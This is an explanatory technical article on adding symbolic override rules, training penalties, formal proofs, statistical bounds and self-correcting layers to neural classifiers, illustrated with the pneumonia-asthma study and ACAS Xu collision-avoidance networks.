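# Symbolic rules on top of neural classifiers: guaranteeing that critical cases are marked unsafe

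## How a rule can overrule a neural classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into labelled groups, such as "safe" and "unsafe". A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes down what makes a case unsafe, the network can get a rare and serious kind of case wrong. One remedy is to add a symbolic rule, an explicit if-then statement that a program can check and a person can read. Whenever the rule's condition holds, the system marks the case unsafe, whatever the network computed. Researchers call systems that combine networks with explicit rules or logic neuro-symbolic, and this is about the simplest design of that kind.

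### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model, including a neural network, trained on the hospital records of 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. The models used findings from admission, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma, to predict who would survive. About 11% of the patients died.

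One of the eight methods learned readable rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give two examples: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient with systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. Both are what a doctor would expect. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

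Without hospital care, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. But the hospitals in the records usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models were trained to predict survival from data that included asthma but not this treatment, so they learned that asthma protects people. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions would have sent home asthmatic patients whose survival depended on being admitted.

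Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, an assumption that fails here. They had little choice, since their database held only patients admitted to hospital, and they considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random. More records of the same kind would have contained the same pattern. Testing would not have exposed the problem either, because an asthmatic patient who survived thanks to intensive care is also a survivor in the test data, so a model that rates this patient "low risk" is scored as correct.

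The two papers from the 1990s list asthma as an input but do not report the asthma rule. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reported that the researchers had decided against using the neural networks on patients, although these were the most accurate models, and had chosen logistic regression instead. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each finding and converts the sum into a probability. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight, which the researchers could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

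The network was more accurate than logistic regression, but how much more depended on the dataset. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who did badly above a randomly chosen patient who did well. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the other, the gap was about 0.02.

The researchers inferred from the rule learner that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks "certainly" had, while Caruana (2017), in lecture slides, wrote "probably". The researchers knew ways to repair a network, such as deleting asthma from its inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients. They held back because they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to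 send them home.

The worry was reasonable, because the asthma pattern turned up again when Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the 14,199 records of the 1997 study. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. In a July 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen patterns that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, but the mechanism is common enough. For example, if a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records cannot show what happens to such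 patients without it.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A neural classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough. The 1997 network produced a number between 0 and 1, and was trained to output 0 for patients who survived and 1 for patients who died. The researchers then chose a threshold, and scores above it were read as predicting death and scores below it as predicting survival.

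The threshold matters because a classifier can be wrong in two ways. A miss is an unsafe case that it labels safe, which here would mean sending home a patient who then dies. A false alarm is a safe case that it labels unsafe, which here would mean giving a hospital bed to someone who did not need it. Lowering the threshold for "unsafe" prevents some misses but causes more false alarms.

Ambrosino and colleagues showed how far this trade between misses and false alarms can go. Their rule learner had no threshold to move, so they set how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, and the program selected new sets of rules to match. When both errors counted equally, the rules were right about 90% of the time on the 4,352 test patients but missed 422 of the 451 who died. Most patients survive, so a model can be accurate by calling nearly everyone low risk. When a miss counted as 30 times worse,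 the misses fell to 15 and the false alarms rose from 18 to 2,395. Accuracy dropped to about 45%, but this was roughly the model the clinicians wanted, because they asked that no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk should die.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the corresponding counts for a neural network on newer data. Of 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an emergency such as respiratory failure that put the patient in intensive care. At the threshold examined, the network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, of whom five had a dire outcome (misses), and admission for the other 292, of whom 218 did not (false alarms). The count of misses calls for some caution, because 132 of the 394 had in fact been treated in hospital,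 and Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

A threshold handles a problem like asthma poorly because it applies to every patient. If the network gives asthmatic patients very low scores, a threshold low enough to catch them also catches everyone with a higher score. A doctor knows something much more specific, which is that asthmatic patients need a hospital bed.

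### The override

A rule can express that knowledge directly. It is built from predicates, which are named conditions that are true or false of a case, such as "the patient has asthma" or "systolic blood pressure is below 60". The trigger is the predicate, or combination of predicates, that makes the rule apply. A critical case is one that the rule requires to be marked unsafe, because missing it would do serious harm.

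Write $x$ for a case, $f(x)$ for the network's label and $T(x)$ for the trigger. The whole system is then

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe} & \text{if } T(x) \text{ is true} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the trigger holds and the network has chosen "safe", the rule overrides that label and replaces it with "unsafe". This happens however confident the network is, even if its score puts the patient at almost no risk. The general term for the stated way of combining the two verdicts is the coupling policy. Here, the policy is that the rule's verdict always takes precedence when the rule applies.

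Under this formula, an override can only change a label from "safe" to "unsafe", so adding one never creates a miss or removes a false alarm. When the trigger is false, the rule leaves the network's label unchanged; it does not certify the case as safe. The formula uses only the network's final label, so engineers can add the rule without retraining the network or understanding how it works internally. This addresses a difficulty that Cooper and colleagues noted in the 1997 study, where they found it hard to modify a trained network to include medical expertise missing from the training data.

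The rule in the formula is a hard constraint, which means the final output must satisfy it on every input where that is possible. The repairs in the pneumonia project were weaker. In the readable model of Caruana and colleagues, each finding adds points to a risk score, and a total of −4 corresponds to a 1.8% chance of death. Suppose a doctor corrects the asthma term to plus one point. An asthma patient whose other findings total −4 then scores −3, which corresponds to a 4.7% chance of death, still less than half the average risk in the data. Whether this patient gets a bed still depends on the threshold. A rule that only adds a weight or a penalty in this way is a soft constraint, because the output may still break it.

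Even in a model made entirely of rules, a rule's result can be less than final. When rules gave conflicting results for a patient, the system of Ambrosino and colleagues took a vote weighted by each rule's strength. The rule about very low blood pressure could therefore be outvoted, which could not happen if it were an override.

An override triggered by "the patient has asthma" would have flagged every patient with asthma on record, even those whose other readings were excellent. It would not have flagged patients for chronic lung disease or chest pain, because nobody on the project had yet thought to write those rules.

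### Override rules in working systems

Programmers were adding such rules to neural networks before anyone studied them formally. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) describes DeepRM, a system in which a neural network assigns computing resources to waiting jobs. The network sometimes selected a job that did not exist, so DeepRM's developers added a few lines of ordinary code that detect this and change the selection to "pass", meaning that no new job starts.

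Katz defines an override rule as a triple $\langle P, Q, \alpha \rangle$. $P$ is a predicate over the network's inputs, $Q$ is a predicate over its outputs, and $\alpha$ is the action that the system must take when both are true. A small example in the paper has a network with two inputs and two possible actions, $y_1$ and $y_2$. For the inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ the actions score 1 and 0, so the network selects $y_1$. Now add the rule

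$$\langle\, x_1 > 0 \wedge x_2 < x_1,\ \text{true},\ y_2 \,\rangle$$

Both input conditions hold, and "true" in the middle means that the rule does not depend on the network's outputs. The system therefore takes $y_2$ instead. If the middle term were $y_2 > 10$, the rule would not apply, because $y_2$ scored only 0. The formula for marking cases unsafe is the special case where $P$ is the trigger, $Q$ is always true and $\alpha$ is the label "unsafe".

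Katz proposes a way to write and maintain these rules. Rules written as scattered pieces of code become hard to follow as they multiply, and it may be unclear which one prevails when two apply. Katz would write each rule as a separate "scenario" that can forbid some of the network's outputs. If a scenario forbids the network's highest-scoring output, the system takes the allowed output with the next-highest score.

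Rules written this way can still conflict. For example, the rule above forbids $y_1$ for certain inputs, and another engineer might add a rule that forbids $y_2$ after the system has chosen it three times in a row. If those inputs keep arriving, both actions end up forbidden and the system halts. Katz suggests running an automatic check for such deadlocks each time someone adds a rule. Rules that can only require the label "unsafe" avoid this problem, because any two that apply to the same case require the same label. Conflicts become possible again if any rule can require "safe".

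### A worked example

Suppose a neural network classifies 10,000 cases, 200 of which are unsafe. Without any rules, it misses 20 of the unsafe cases and marks 300 safe cases as unsafe.

Engineers now add one rule, which applies to 100 of the 10,000 cases. Of these 100 cases, 40 are truly unsafe. The network had already flagged 34 of the unsafe cases and 16 of the 60 safe ones, so the rule changes nothing for those 50. It changes the other 50 from "safe" to "unsafe", which corrects six misses and creates 44 false alarms.

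| | Network alone | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases flagged | 180 | 186 |
| Misses | 20 | 14 |
| False alarms | 300 | 344 |
| Safe cases passed | 9,500 | 9,456 |

The rule makes the classifier slightly less accurate. Errors rise from 320 to 358, and accuracy falls from 96.8% to about 96.4%. Accuracy alone would therefore favor removing the rule, but whether six fewer misses justify 44 more false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

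The override changes the error rates more among the cases that trigger the rule than across all cases. The network alone missed six of the 40 unsafe cases in this group, or 15%. With the override, the system misses none, and it would miss none in the next batch either, provided that it evaluates the trigger correctly and nothing later changes the label. However, the override also marks all 60 safe cases in the group as unsafe, while the network alone wrongly flagged only 16.

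The 14 remaining misses are among the 9,900 cases where the trigger is false. Of these cases, 160 are unsafe, and the network marks 146 of them unsafe, as it did without the rule.

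## What such a rule guarantees and what it assumes

The guarantee that comes with an override fits on one line. With $T$ for the trigger, as before,

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad T(x) \text{ is true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{output}(x) = \text{unsafe}$$

The guarantee follows from the definition of the override, which marks a case unsafe whenever the trigger is true, whatever the network outputs. It therefore holds however inaccurate the network is, even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Establishing the guarantee requires no test set, and engineers don't need to recheck it when they retrain or replace the network.

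But it covers only cases where the trigger is true, and it fixes the label without making the label correct.

### Four assumptions

In the formula, $T(x)$ is the value a program computed from the data it had. The guarantee protects an actual patient only if four other conditions hold.

The guarantee assumes that the rule expresses what people want. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a system can provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended. A rule can leave out patients it should cover, or it can be too broad. For example, a hospital that wants to admit people with active asthma might write a rule that also covers everyone who had asthma as a child.

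The guarantee holds only if the program evaluates the trigger correctly. If nobody recorded a patient's asthma, the trigger is false and the rule does not apply. Suppose the records list asthma for 95% of the patients who have it. The override then catches at least 95% of them, and the network decides the rest. The logic is still certain, but the protection is now probabilistic. The problem is worse when a second neural network has to recognise the condition, because that network can make mistakes or learn the wrong meaning for a predicate.

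**The guarantee assumes that the rule runs on every input and that no later step overrides it.** Ordinary software can break this assumption in many ways. An overnight job might call the network directly, an error handler might return "safe" when the rule crashes, or a later step might relabel patients to fit the number of free beds. Engineers can look for such gaps by reading the code, which is much easier than reading a network. But according to Marra and colleagues, establishing when guarantees about single components extend to a complete system is an open research problem.

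**The rest of the system acts on the label.** An "unsafe" label helps a patient only if someone then provides a bed.

### Penalties during training

Developers can also use a rule while they train the network. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and developers can add a penalty to it for breaking the rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a penalty for any constraint $K$ on a network's yes-or-no outputs. If $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to output $i$ being "yes", the semantic loss is

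$$L^s(K, p) \;\propto\; -\log \sum_{\mathbf{y}\,\models K}\;\; \prod_{i:\,y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum runs over every combination of outputs $\mathbf{y}$ that satisfies the constraint, and gives the probability of satisfying it if each output were drawn independently with its own probability. The semantic loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as this probability approaches zero. Training minimises the existing loss plus $w$ times the semantic loss, where developers choose the weight $w$.

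When a rule marks cases unsafe and its trigger is true, only the output "unsafe" satisfies it, so the penalty formula reduces to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's probability for "unsafe". With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1.

The asthma case shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients in the records died, so that the training labels call the other 95% safe, and that the network gives all of them the same $p$. With the usual logarithmic loss for the labels, the total is lowest at

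$$p = \frac{0.05 + w}{1 + w}$$

At $w = 0.5$ this is about 0.37, and a network that picks the more likely label still classifies these patients as safe. The label changes only when $w$ exceeds 0.9. A real network also gives different patients different scores, so some could still be classified as safe even with a larger weight, and training does not control the network's output on inputs outside the training data.

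Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on constraints much harder than a single if-then rule. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest route between two points on a small grid, and the marked segments had to form a valid path. The penalty raised the share of valid paths on test examples from 7% to 70%. In another task, a network predicted how people would rank four types of sushi, and the share of valid rankings rose from about 3% to 55%. These are large improvements, but 30% and 45% of the outputs still broke the constraint. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares this penalty, called semantic loss, with a layer that makes every prediction satisfy the constraint by construction. On sudoku, networks trained with the penalty reached a consistency of only 0.23 to 0.42, where 1 means full consistency with the constraint. A penalty would probably do better on a single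 if-then rule, which is easier to learn than sudoku, but it still wouldn't guarantee that the network follows the rule.

Marra and colleagues also distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties encourage compliance, but they allow trade-offs and cannot ensure that future outputs comply. To enforce a rule, a system needs an explicit step, such as an override, that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects outputs at runtime.

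In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree that penalties guarantee nothing, but warn that correcting a network only after training may give worse results than training it with the constraint in place, so they build the constraint into a trainable layer. For a simple override, the disadvantage of waiting until after training is probably small, and is mainly that some of the training effort goes to cases the rule will decide anyway.

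*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems on four spectrums: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). The assurances spectrum runs from networks trained without any stated requirements to networks whose architecture has the requirements built in. Soft and hard constraints are in the middle, along with "shield layers" that give forbidden outputs a probability of zero. The paper also describes checking predictions afterwards and removing those that break a rule, much as an override does. It counts this as a move from relaxed to verified constraints.

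Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment only qualitative. For critical cases, the division between soft and hard constraints in Marra and colleagues is more useful, because only a hard constraint rules out a violation, even though the two may be close together on the spectrum. Chiatti and colleagues also hope that differentiable methods, which can be used in training a network, will replace much of the hand-written code that now surrounds networks in industry. Many overrides are written this way, and a replacement would keep their guarantee only if it enforced the rule exactly.

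### Proofs about a fixed network

Engineers can also leave the output alone and try to prove that the network never breaks the rule. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu were exploring whether 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can keep its course) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

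Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They first had to define this situation in numbers. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The Reluplex program then searches these ranges for an input on which the network chooses "clear of conflict". The property is false if the program finds one, and proved if it can show that none exists.

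The search is difficult because the network has 300 internal units, called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which of these two states each unit is in, what remains is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of states. Reluplex avoids most of them by extending simplex so that some units can be temporarily inconsistent while it works on the equations. It repairs these units as it goes, and considers a unit's two states separately only after several repairs have failed. The property held on all 42 networks tested, and checking them took about eight hours of computing in total.

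Reluplex did not prove every property. One concerned aircraft with a large vertical separation where the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left, but Reluplex found an input where it did neither. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address this. For two further properties, Reluplex ran out of time on some or all of the networks tested. Verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so the hardest instances can take impractically long. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their precautions against rounding errors do not make its answers fully certain.

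Within the ranges it covers, a sound proof is as strong as an override, and the aircraft doesn't have to run anything extra. But the proof applies to one particular network, so retraining means proving the property again. The ranges are also narrow. At the speeds in the example, the two aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in under a second, and the proof does not cover an aircraft 2,000 feet away. Changing one number could extend an override to that distance, whereas a proof over wider ranges might fail or never finish. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

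### Statistical bounds on the miss rate

Where nobody can write a rule or complete a proof, developers can still measure how often a network misses critical cases. Suppose it misses none of 300 independent critical test cases. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be just below 1%, in which case the network would miss nearly 100 of the next 10,000 critical cases.

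Drug researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$, so researchers can't conclude that the drug never causes it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 300 test patients had asthma, the limit for asthma patients would be 3/50, or 6%. To bring a limit down to one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 critical cases without a miss.

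Instead of testing a finished classifier, developers can choose its threshold so that a bound holds. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a ceiling $\alpha$ on the more serious error, here the miss rate, and then makes the other error as rare as possible. The obvious method is to pick the threshold at which the observed miss rate just meets the ceiling. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried it on 1,000 simulated datasets, and in about half of them the true error rate was above the ceiling. They therefore use a more cautious threshold, which keeps the chance of exceeding the ceiling below a chosen $\delta$. Their method needs at least

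$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1 - \alpha)}$$

critical cases that played no part in training. For a ceiling of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, that is 299 cases, and with so few the threshold must catch every one of them.

Even a modest limit on misses is hard to guarantee for rare conditions because they provide few cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the example of mesothelioma, a cancer, for which a 5% limit required 59 held-out patients but the dataset contained only 31. Rava and Gang (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that limiting misses can also leave the false-alarm rate unacceptably high when the two groups overlap. They propose leaving uncertain cases undecided so that both error rates stay within limits.

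Conformal risk control gives a different kind of bound. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. Here, a higher $\lambda$ means a lower threshold for "unsafe". Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the classifier misses critical case $i$ at that setting and 0 if it catches it, and let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the average over $n$ critical cases set aside for calibration. The method chooses

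$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, in this case 1. The resulting guarantee for the next critical case is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat{\lambda})\big] \le \alpha$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ allows for the worst outcome, a miss on the next case. With 300 calibration cases and $\alpha$ at 1%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/301 ≤ 0.01, so the method accepts up to two misses. Neyman-Pearson classification would accept none on the same data. If $\alpha$ is below 1/301, the method has to use its most cautious setting, which here marks everything unsafe.

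Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee because it bounds only the average risk. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that this average is over the calibration data as well as the new case. A hospital has only one calibration set, so its own miss rate may be above $\alpha$. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) puts the chance of exceeding the target under this sort of control at around 50%. An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on images of gut polyps is consistent with this. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have been above 10%.

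The method also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A change in the patient population can violate this assumption. Raising $\lambda$ must also never increase the loss, which is true for misses. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly without this condition, and extends the method to losses that don't meet it.

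### A single unusual patient

Consider a patient with asthma and a combination of other findings that no earlier patient had.

| Assurance | What it ensures for this patient |
|---|---|
| Override | The label is "unsafe" if the program finds asthma in the record and no later step changes the label |
| Penalty during training | Nothing, although "unsafe" may be more likely |
| Proof about a fixed network | The label is "unsafe" if the patient's data fall within the proved ranges and nobody has changed the network |
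| Statistical bound | Nothing for this patient alone, only a limit on the miss rate across similar patients |

Better statistics cannot fully close the gap in the last row. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact guarantees for each individual input are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when inputs vary continuously, only a trivial answer, one too broad to be useful, can meet such a guarantee without those assumptions. A hospital could calibrate on asthma patients alone, but the bound would still hold only on average across asthma patients, not for this particular patient.

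An override avoids the problem by giving a trivial answer to one group only, the patients with recorded asthma.

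## Correcting a classifier's output when a rule is broken

An override is easy to define for two labels, because a case that can't be labeled "safe" must be labeled "unsafe". With more labels, a rule can forbid one answer without determining which should replace it. The ACAS Xu networks choose among five advisories, so a rule against "clear of conflict" still leaves four different turns. In 2021 Klas Leino and colleagues designed the self-correcting network for rules of this kind. It adds a correction layer to an ordinary trained network. The layer checks the network's scores against a list of rules and reorders the scores if they break a rule.

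### Rules about the order of scores

Leino and colleagues call their rules safe-ordering constraints. Each one joins a condition on the input to a required order among the label scores:

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ are the network's scores for the $m$ labels, and $P$ is any condition a program can check. $Q$ consists of comparisons such as $y_i > y_j$, joined by "and" or "or". In the asthma override, $P$ is "the patient has asthma" and $Q$ is $y_{\text{unsafe}} > y_{\text{safe}}$.

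Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for ACAS Xu, and nine of them fit. One is the rule about an intruder (the other aircraft) that is directly ahead and approaching, when "clear of conflict" must not be the top advice. ACAS Xu gives its best advice the lowest score, so engineers would first reverse the signs. With the highest score winning, the required order is

$$y_{\text{weak left}} > y_{\text{clear}} \;\lor\; y_{\text{weak right}} > y_{\text{clear}} \;\lor\; y_{\text{strong left}} > y_{\text{clear}} \;\lor\; y_{\text{strong right}} > y_{\text{clear}}$$

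where $\lor$ means "or". Another rule applies when the intruder is more than ten miles away and far slower. "Clear of conflict" must then not be the worst of the five, so it has to beat at least one turn. The rule that does not fit limits the score of "clear of conflict" to 1,500. It compares a score with a fixed number, and safe-ordering constraints can only compare scores with each other.

### From a broken rule to a new order

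For each input, the correction layer first finds the active rules, those whose condition is true. If the network's scores already satisfy all of them, the layer passes the scores on unchanged.

Otherwise the layer looks for an order that satisfies every active rule. A rule containing "or" offers alternatives, so the layer takes one alternative from each active rule, which gives a list of comparisons. It then treats the list as a graph in which each label is a point and an arrow runs from label $i$ to label $j$ if $y_i$ has to be greater than $y_j$. If the arrows form a cycle, no scores can satisfy the list, because a score would have to be greater than itself. If there is no cycle, some order always works. The graph is useful because a contradiction can involve many rules. For example, if one rule puts A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A, any two of the rules are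 compatible but all three together are not.

Once the layer has a list without a cycle, it sorts the labels so that every arrow points from a higher place to a lower one (a topological sort). Where the arrows allow more than one order, it uses the network's own order as a guide. The layer then reassigns the existing scores in the new order, with the highest score going to the label in first place.

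Take the rule about a distant, slow intruder, and suppose the network produces the scores in the first row:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
| After | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

"Clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which breaks the rule. If the layer places it above "weak right", it moves up from fifth place to third, and "weak right" and "strong left" each drop one place. Swapping the 100 and the 140 would have been a smaller change that also satisfied the rule. The pilot or autopilot would receive the same advice, "weak left", in every version.

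The rule about an intruder straight ahead can change the advice itself. If the network scores "clear of conflict" highest, the layer reorders the scores so that a turn comes first. Because it uses the network's order as a guide, it will tend to choose a turn that already scored well. But the layer guarantees only that the top advice will not be "clear of conflict", so a left turn and a right turn both satisfy the rule, even when one of them is a mistake.

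Rearranged scores also no longer measure the network's confidence in each class. Suppose a network gives a patient with asthma 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "unsafe". The layer swaps the two numbers, so the record shows "unsafe" at 0.97. The corrected output therefore looks more confident when the network was more confident in its wrong answer. A hospital that shows such scores to doctors should also show that a rule changed them.

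### Abstaining when the rules contradict each other

If every combination of alternatives contains a cycle, the layer returns no label. For example, one rule might require "strong right" to rank first when an intruder is close on the left, while another forbids "strong right" when there is restricted airspace on the right. When both rules apply, "strong right" has to rank above all four alternatives and also below one of them, so any label the layer returned would break a rule.

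The layer abstains only when the rules contradict each other on an input. A low or nearly tied top score does not make it abstain, and neither does an unfamiliar input. Because abstaining depends only on the rules and the input, not on the network, engineers can check for contradictions before deploying the system. Leino and colleagues relied on this for the aircraft networks, where each network's rules are compatible on every possible input, so the layer never abstains. Where contradictions are possible, someone must decide in advance what an aircraft or a hospital does when it receives no label.

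### When the network's answer survives

The designers wanted the layer to leave the network's decisions alone as far as possible. They call the property transparency: if any order that satisfies the active rules has the network's top label on top, the layer keeps that label. In symbols, with $F(x)$ for the network's label, $F^{\Phi}(x)$ for the corrected one and $\Phi(x, y)$ for "the scores $y$ satisfy all the rules at $x$",

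$$\exists y \,\big(\Phi(x, y) \,\wedge\, \arg\max_i y_i = F(x)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; F^{\Phi}(x) = F(x)$$

Transparency applies only to the top label. To achieve it, the layer can't accept the first cycle-free list of comparisons it finds, because that list might demote the top label when another would have kept it. In the table above, placing "clear of conflict" over "weak left" would satisfy the rule but change the advice unnecessarily.

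An accuracy guarantee follows. Let $F^{*}(x)$ be the correct label, and assume that the correct label never breaks a rule:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is a } y \text{ with } \Phi(x, y) \text{ and } \arg\max_i y_i = F^{*}(x)$$

Under this assumption, the corrected network is right wherever the original network is right. If the original network's label is correct, the assumption provides a permitted order with that label on top, and transparency then requires the layer to keep the label. The correction can change a wrong answer into a right one or into a different wrong one.

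The accuracy theorem assumes that the correct label never breaks a rule. Where it does, the corrected network gives a wrong answer or none, whatever the original network did. Some rules can't cause this, such as DeepRM's check against selecting a job that does not exist, because a nonexistent job is never the right choice. Precautionary rules can, because people deliberately write them to cover more cases than are truly unsafe. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the override turned 44 correct labels into false alarms. The theorem does not apply to such rules, which are the kind someone protecting asthma patients would write.

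Even carefully written aircraft rules can conflict with the correct answer. The networks imitate lookup tables, so the table's advice is the natural standard of correctness. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the rules against the tables. They converted each of the five tables, one for each possible previous advice, into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that gives exactly the same advice. They then searched the diagrams for states where the advice breaks a rule.

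The rule forbidding "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead held in all five tables. Another rule, which requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, failed in the two tables for aircraft whose previous advice was a right turn. Katz and colleagues had written that rule only for aircraft whose previous advice was "clear of conflict", and it holds in that case. If an engineer applied it more widely, a self-correcting network would replace the table's advice with "strong right" and satisfy its specification. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the rules should count as the ground truth in such a conflict, but leave the question open. Without an answer, we cannot tell whether the correction removes an error or adds one.

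### A rival that changes the network

Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a method that builds the rules into the network during training. ART's penalty is stricter than the semantic loss, which is calculated on individual training examples. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a tiny network that reads an object's speed and direction and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". The rule requires "report" for objects in front of the car that are stationary or coming closer. At speed 4 and direction 1, the untrained network breaks this rule by scoring "report" at 1.5 and "ignore" at 5.25.

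ART calculates limits on the scores over the rule's whole range of speeds and directions, not just for single inputs like this one. For the untrained network, the "report" score lies between −4.25 and 6.25, and the "ignore" score between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst case, "ignore" is therefore ahead by 11.875. Training treats this lead as a penalty and lowers it along with the ordinary loss. When the penalty reaches zero, the network provably follows the rule on every input in the range.

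The limits are often too pessimistic, because the lowest "report" and the highest "ignore" may never occur for the same input. ART therefore keeps splitting the range into smaller regions, where it can calculate tighter limits. In the example, it reached zero after 11 rounds of training, with 76 regions.

A network trained this way needs no correction afterwards. ART can also enforce rules that compare a score with a fixed number, which safe-ordering constraints cannot express. But the penalty may never reach zero, and training also changes the network's outputs on inputs that no rule covers.

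Simpler retraining seems to work less well. Lin and colleagues retrained eight of the aircraft networks on inputs that broke the rules, but most of the rules still failed afterwards. This is a reason to doubt Katz and colleagues' plan to repair a faulty ACAS Xu network by retraining it.

### The aircraft results

The ACAS Xu networks are a standard test for this kind of work, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 checks on them. Of the 45 networks, 36 were known to break at least one of their rules. Leino and colleagues reported these results for the 36:

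| | Networks that follow all their rules | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0 of 36 | 100% |
| ART | 36 of 36 | 94.4% |
| Self-correcting networks | 36 of 36 | 100% |

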